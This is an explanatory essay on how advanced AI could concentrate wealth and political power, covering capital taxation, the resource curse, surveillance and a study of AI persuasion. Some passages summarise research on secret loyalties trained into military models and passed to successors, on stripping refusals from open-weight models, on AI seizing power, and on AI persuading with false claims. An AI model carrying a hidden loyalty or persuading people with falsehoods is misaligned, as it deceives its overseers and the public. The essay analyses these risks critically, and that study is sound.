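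Wealth is distributed much more unequally than income. Economists measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and 1 when one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth, and probably above 0.9 for publicly traded shares. If all income came from wealth and all wealth earned the same rate of return, the Gini coefficient for income would rise to about 0.75, compared with 0.63 in the most unequal country on record. Trammell and Patel expect it to rise above 0.75, because the poorer half of Americans hold about half their wealth in property, and a cheap house does not help make robots or chips.

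The gap in wealth would also keep growing. Suppose capital earns 20% a year and two families start with equal fortunes. One spends half its income, so its fortune grows by 10% a year, while the other spends a quarter and grows its fortune by 15%. After fifty years the second family is about nine times as rich. Today a poor person with a good idea or a well-paid skill can become richer than someone who inherited a fortune, but that would no longer be possible if machines came up with the ideas and did the work.

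Trammell and Patel add that large investors get into the best companies first. In the United States, private firms hold 19% of corporate capital, up from 8% in 2000. Their example was xAI, whose shares ordinary savers couldn't buy in 2025. xAI now belongs to SpaceX, which sold shares to the public in June 2026. Revell (2026) reports in *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO* that Anthropic set aside up to 20% of its offering for small investors. These offerings only slightly weaken the claim that the public will be shut out. Anthropic was already worth about $1.1 trillion at the offer price, so its early backers had made most of the gain to that point, and people without savings still can't buy shares.

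### Competition, human work and taxes

Competition between developers would not prevent a few owners from taking most of the gains. If a hundred firms sold equally good AI workers, none could charge much more than the cost of chips and electricity. The developers would earn little, but people would still have to compete with AI workers at that price. Income would move from the owners of models to the owners of chips, power stations, robots and land rather than back to workers.

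A stronger objection is that people would still have work to do. The technology analyst Ben Thompson expects them to find new work, as they did when farming stopped employing most of them, according to Slashdot's *Stratechery Pushes Back on AI Capital Dystopia Predictions*. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect people to find new work. Trammell and Patel accept that labour's share of income might rise if some important goods still needed people. Their conclusion applies only if machines could do the new work too.

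Wages could fall before automation was complete, however. The economist David Ricardo concluded late in life that machinery in the Industrial Revolution might be lowering wages while raising output. Paul Krugman notes that economists still dispute whether Ricardo was right about his own time, but the mechanism is sound, and Korinek and Suh's simulations produce the same result. Karger and colleagues' economists also assumed rapid progress, not the end of human work, when they forecast that wealth would become more concentrated by 2050.

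Trammell and Patel's remedy is a steep, progressive tax on capital, with heavier taxes on large inheritances. They think redistribution would become easier in one respect, because governments would no longer need high pay to encourage people to work. But the tax would slow growth. In Korinek and Suh's model, the economy grows by 18% a year when households save 56% of their income, but would grow by only 13% if a tax reduced saving to 46%. Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, treats who ends up paying a capital tax as a separate question from whether labour's share would really fall to zero. Today workers can bear part of the tax, because they earn less if it leads firms to buy fewer tools. They would no longer bear it in this way if production didn't need workers.

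Preventing poverty would take much lower taxes than preventing inequality. If output rose tenfold and owners of capital received all of it, a 10% tax on their income would raise as much as everyone earns today. One country could probably collect that on its own. A tax high enough to stop fortunes from diverging would be harder to sustain, because owners could invest elsewhere. Suppose an investor has equal amounts in two countries, and one raises its tax. If capital earns 5% a year and the investor reinvests all the earnings in the other country, that country will have twice as much of the investor's capital as the first after about a decade. If capital earns 100% a year, this takes no more than a year.

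Robot factories could also move more easily than today's factories, since they wouldn't need skilled workers nearby. Trammell and Patel therefore think the tax would need international agreement. Today's tax havens are small countries that others can pressure without losing much themselves. In a fully automated world, the country that attracted the most capital might outgrow all the others combined, leaving them too weak, economically or militarily, to force it to join the agreement.

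## How AI could free rulers from needing other people

A tax on the owners of machines helps other people only if the government collecting it still has to answer to those people. Governments do so partly because of elections and partly because a ruler needs soldiers and police to enforce orders, officials to carry them out, workers to keep the country running and taxpayers to pay for it. All of these people can refuse, but if AI did their work, their refusal would no longer constrain the ruler.

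In March 1920, rebel troops occupied Berlin and installed the nationalist politician Wolfgang Kapp as chancellor. Senior officials ignored his orders, the central bank would not release money, and a general strike cut off electricity and transport. Kapp gave up after four days because too few people would help him govern. If machines had run the ministries, the bank and the power stations, he might have remained chancellor.

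The same dependence may explain why many people have rights. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) draws on historical research to argue that states built schools and extended the vote partly because they needed educated workers and willing soldiers.

### Whom AI could replace

AI can weaken the check that soldiers and police place on a ruler long before it reaches human level, because the ruler does not have to replace all of them. Suppose a government needs 100,000 soldiers and police to put down a national protest, and half of them would refuse to shoot. If drones and better surveillance let 20,000 do the job, the government can pick the 20,000 it trusts most and do without those who would refuse.

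Today's systems help with only part of what soldiers and police do. Narrow AI can recognise a face in a crowd or guide a drone, but people still launch, repair and supply the drones. A ruler would need capable robots to replace the people who search houses or guard prisoners for months.

AI agents can already sort applications, draft regulations and search records for suspects, work that once required many clerks who might leak or stall. Running a ministry also involves negotiating and handling cases nobody foresaw, so replacing its senior staff would probably take human-level AI. AI may also refuse some orders, because developers train their models to decline certain requests. When AI replaces officials, the power to refuse passes from thousands of people to the few who decide how a model behaves. A government can avoid even that check by training its own model or removing the refusals from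 an open-weight one.

Workers can still stop a country by striking. Today's AI systems might keep some offices going, but they can't drive most lorries or repair a power line. Even so, a ruler who needs people may be able to force them to work. In Planned Obsolescence, Cotra similarly argues that AI systems that seize power for themselves might control the world while still depending on people for key physical tasks.

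Taxpayers are the furthest from being replaceable. Anthropic and OpenAI together sold about $27 billion in the third quarter of 2026, a yearly rate of $108 billion. If the American government took all of that money, it would have about 2% of the roughly $5 trillion it collects each year. AI could replace the taxes people pay only after it had taken over a large part of the economy.

### Three ways to lose the check

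Three accounts published in 2025 start from this dependence but disagree about who would end up with power.

| Account | Who gains power | Does anyone plan it? |
|---|---|---|
| Sudden seizure | A small group, perhaps one person | Yes |
| Gradual disempowerment | Possibly no person at all | No |
| Intelligence curse | Governments and companies that live off AI | No, they follow their incentives |

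Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe the sudden version in *AI-Enabled Coups*, a report for the research organisation Forethought about AI that surpasses the best human experts in fields such as strategy, hacking and weapons design. A head of government might have the army's AI systems built to obey him personally, even when his orders were illegal. Someone at an AI company might train a secret loyalty into a model that the army then buys, and if that model helped to train its successors, it could pass the loyalty on. A small group might also keep the best models to itself. People who plot an ordinary coup have to recruit others, any of whom may betray them, but with enough AI workers and armed robots they would need to recruit hardly anyone.

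This could happen while most of the economy still ran as it does now. But an army would first have to give AI control of a large share of its weapons, and its officers have strong reason to check whose orders the AI follows. These checks should catch an open loyalty to one person more easily than a hidden one. No country has an army that can fight without soldiers, so today's systems could at most help plotters with planning, hacking and propaganda.

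Kulveit and colleagues describe how people could lose power without anyone seizing it. Firms that keep people in charge lose business to firms that let AI decide, and governments that rely on human officials fall behind rival states. Wages fall, so people's choices as consumers have less influence on the economy (consumer spending is now about 70% of American output). Companies that have grown rich from AI use their money to influence laws and public opinion in favour of more AI. In the milder outcome, people live comfortably and still vote, but politicians pass laws that AI wrote and nobody fully understands. In the worse one, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until many people can't afford necessities.

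Each of these steps would look like ordinary adoption of a useful tool, which makes the account both plausible and hard to test. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If progress stalled while states still needed people for a tenth of their essential work, those people could keep considerable influence, as Kapp's officials did.

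In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) expect humans to remain in control, at least for a while, but with only a few holding power. They argue that states and companies invest in ordinary people because people bring in taxes and profits and can threaten those in power by voting or revolting. If most revenue came from AI, a government would have no financial reason to fund schools. Parents might still want human teachers, but they would have no wages to pay them with.

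### What happened in countries with oil

Drago and Laine compare such a government to one funded by oil. Political scientists call countries with oil-funded governments rentier states, and have studied for decades whether oil makes them worse governed, an effect known as the resource curse. Companies paid 11.5% of the average rich country's government revenue in 2022, whereas Saudi Arabia's government gets about 75% of its revenue from oil. The Intelligence Curse suggests watching for rich countries whose revenue starts to look like Saudi Arabia's.

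Research supports part of the comparison. In *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?*, Ross (2015) reviewed hundreds of studies and concluded that oil makes authoritarian governments last longer. No country with more oil and gas income than Mexico had successfully become democratic since 1960. A statistical summary of 29 studies also found that oil harms democracy.

Haber and Menaldo disputed this in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), arguing that earlier studies had mistaken other differences between countries for an effect of oil. Using data going back to 1800, they found no general tendency for oil to favour dictatorship. Andersen and Ross re-examined the question and found the effect only from about 1980. Smith and Waldner, in *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, think the effect is almost entirely confined to the monarchies of the Arabian Peninsula, and that oil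 may even have helped some new democracies elsewhere to last.

Until the 1970s, foreign companies owned much of the oil in poor countries and kept much of the profit. Governments then took over the fields, and prices rose steeply. If oil strengthened rulers only once they received the money themselves, AI would free a government from needing its taxpayers only if that government could capture the profits from AI. Most governments have no leading AI company to tax, and competition may leave the companies with little profit.

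The prediction that states would stop investing in their people has less support. Smith (2013), in *The Resource Curse Exorcised*, compared countries before and after major resource discoveries since 1950. On average, incomes and education rose and infant mortality fell, but democratic institutions weakened. This pattern is closer to Kulveit and colleagues' milder outcome than to the poverty that Drago and Laine fear.

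But countries vary widely around that average. Oman and Equatorial Guinea earned about the same from natural resources per person between 1995 and 2014, slightly above $8,000 a year, and each had been under a single autocrat since the 1970s. From 1971 to 2010, child deaths per thousand births fell from 159 to 9 in Oman but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea. Eibl and Hertog (2024), in *From Rents to Welfare*, attribute such differences to rulers' fear of rebellion. Oman's rulers faced a serious rebellion in the 1960s and 1970s and used welfare to win people over. Eibl and Hertog also find support for this explanation in data from many countries.

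If they are right, an AI that suppressed revolts would be more dangerous than oil, because it would remove the ruler's reason to be generous as well as his need for taxes. Oil states also still need soldiers and officials. For both reasons, Drago and Laine have good grounds to expect human-level AI to be worse than oil.

Their case is weaker for established democracies. Norway was a stable democracy with honest officials long before it found oil, and its oil fund now holds more than $300,000 per citizen. Masi and Ricciuti studied 12 countries in *The heterogeneous effect of oil discoveries on democracy* and found that oil usually harmed democracy in the long run, but not where democracy was already strong. Bhavnani, Fasolin and Lupu (2026) found a similar pattern within Brazil in *Oil Windfalls and a Conditional Political Resource Curse*. Brazil divides offshore oil royalties among municipalities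 almost at random, and the money helped incumbents win re-election only where institutions were weak. The countries that lead in AI differ greatly in how far courts and voters restrain their governments, so the same technology could have very different political effects in each.

### Surveillance and censorship

Some tools that would reduce a ruler's fear of revolt already exist. In *AI-tocracy* (2023), the economists Beraja, Kao, Yang and Yuchtman matched Chinese police purchases of facial recognition with records of local protests and found that police bought more of it after unrest. Good weather normally brings out more protesters, but it had less effect in places that had already bought more facial recognition. This is fairly good evidence that narrow AI suppresses protest, although those places may have tightened control in other ways too.

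The evidence on censorship is thinner. In March 2025, TechCrunch reported on a leaked Chinese database of 133,000 texts intended for a language model that flags politically sensitive material, including complaints about corrupt police and rural poverty. Language models can often recognise allusions and irony that keyword filters miss. But the leak did not show how well the system worked or who used it.

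Finding the organisers of a protest before it starts is much harder, because they are rare. Suppose 1,000 people in a population of ten million are planning one, and an AI that reads everyone's messages flags 99% of them but also 1% of everyone else. It flags 990 people who are organising the protest and about 100,000 who are not. Police officers then have to investigate about a hundred people for every organiser they find, and those officers may leak information or refuse to take part. Today's systems reduce the number of people a secret police needs, but an AI able to carry out the investigations itself could bring that number near zero.

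### Persuasion

Rulers also depend on people to argue for them. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments, with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations, that tested whether AI is more persuasive than skilled people. In three of them, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI, typically for 14 minutes, and rated it again. The researchers compared the change in their ratings with the change among people who had chatted about something unrelated to politics.

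| Human persuaders | Shift in agreement (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament of 1,154 people | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters had chosen the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win up to £1,000. They lost even after coaching in which they practised against the AI and saw what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations.

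The AI won mainly because it wrote more. It wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human length and speed, it only tied with the coached debaters. Persuasion rose with the number of factual claims in a conversation, and false claims worked about as well as true ones because participants could hardly tell them apart.

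In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI raised the average gift by 21 pence, while the professional canvassers raised it by less than 7 pence, although their firm had spent seven years raising money for the charity.

Most of the effect wore off. When the researchers asked again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to detect statistically. The effect on donations had disappeared after about four and a half months. The participants were also paid volunteers, and few voters would spend 14 minutes arguing with a government's chatbot. One conversation is therefore unlikely to keep a ruler in power, but people who consult the same AI every day might change their opinions more.

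A ruler may care more that AI can campaign without volunteers. Holding fourteen-minute conversations with ten million voters would take about 1,300 people working full time for a year. A president who wanted to cancel an election might not find 1,300 people willing to argue for it, but he would need only one compliant model. Hackenburg and colleagues add that even if both sides had the same AI, its developer could influence the result by deciding which positions it would argue for. They also think cheap persuasion could help small charities and activists against richer opponents.

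### What might still restrain a ruler

Narayanan and Kapoor's distinction between capability and power is a good answer to the fear that AI will take control by itself, since people decide what it may do. But it doesn't address well the risk that a ruler will use AI to govern without needing other people, because the ruler may be the one who decides. Limits on an AI's access to weapons or police files protect citizens only if someone other than the ruler can enforce them.

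Competition offers better protection, at least between countries. *AGI is not a milestone* points out that hundreds of thousands of people work on AI, mostly in private companies, so no country can keep its methods secret for long. Competition helps much less within a country. Citizens can download a model almost as good as the government's and use it to organise, check official claims and write to voters, but the government still has its cameras, phone records, drones and authority to make arrests. Giving both sides similar models would therefore make an election fairer but do little to prevent a coup.

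Law and divided authority have the best record, as Norway and the stronger municipalities in Brazil suggest. A legislature could forbid the police from searching everyone's messages and require two independent officials to approve any order to an armed robot. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want developers to train models that refuse to help with coups, and want outside experts to test the models for hidden loyalties. Such rules would spread the power to refuse among several institutions instead of leaving it to one company.

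But a court has no troops. Its rulings restrain a president because officials and soldiers will obey the court even if he doesn't, and AI might replace those people. The institutions that held up in the oil states also had human staff. Legal limits are therefore easier to establish while governments need people than to restore once they don't.
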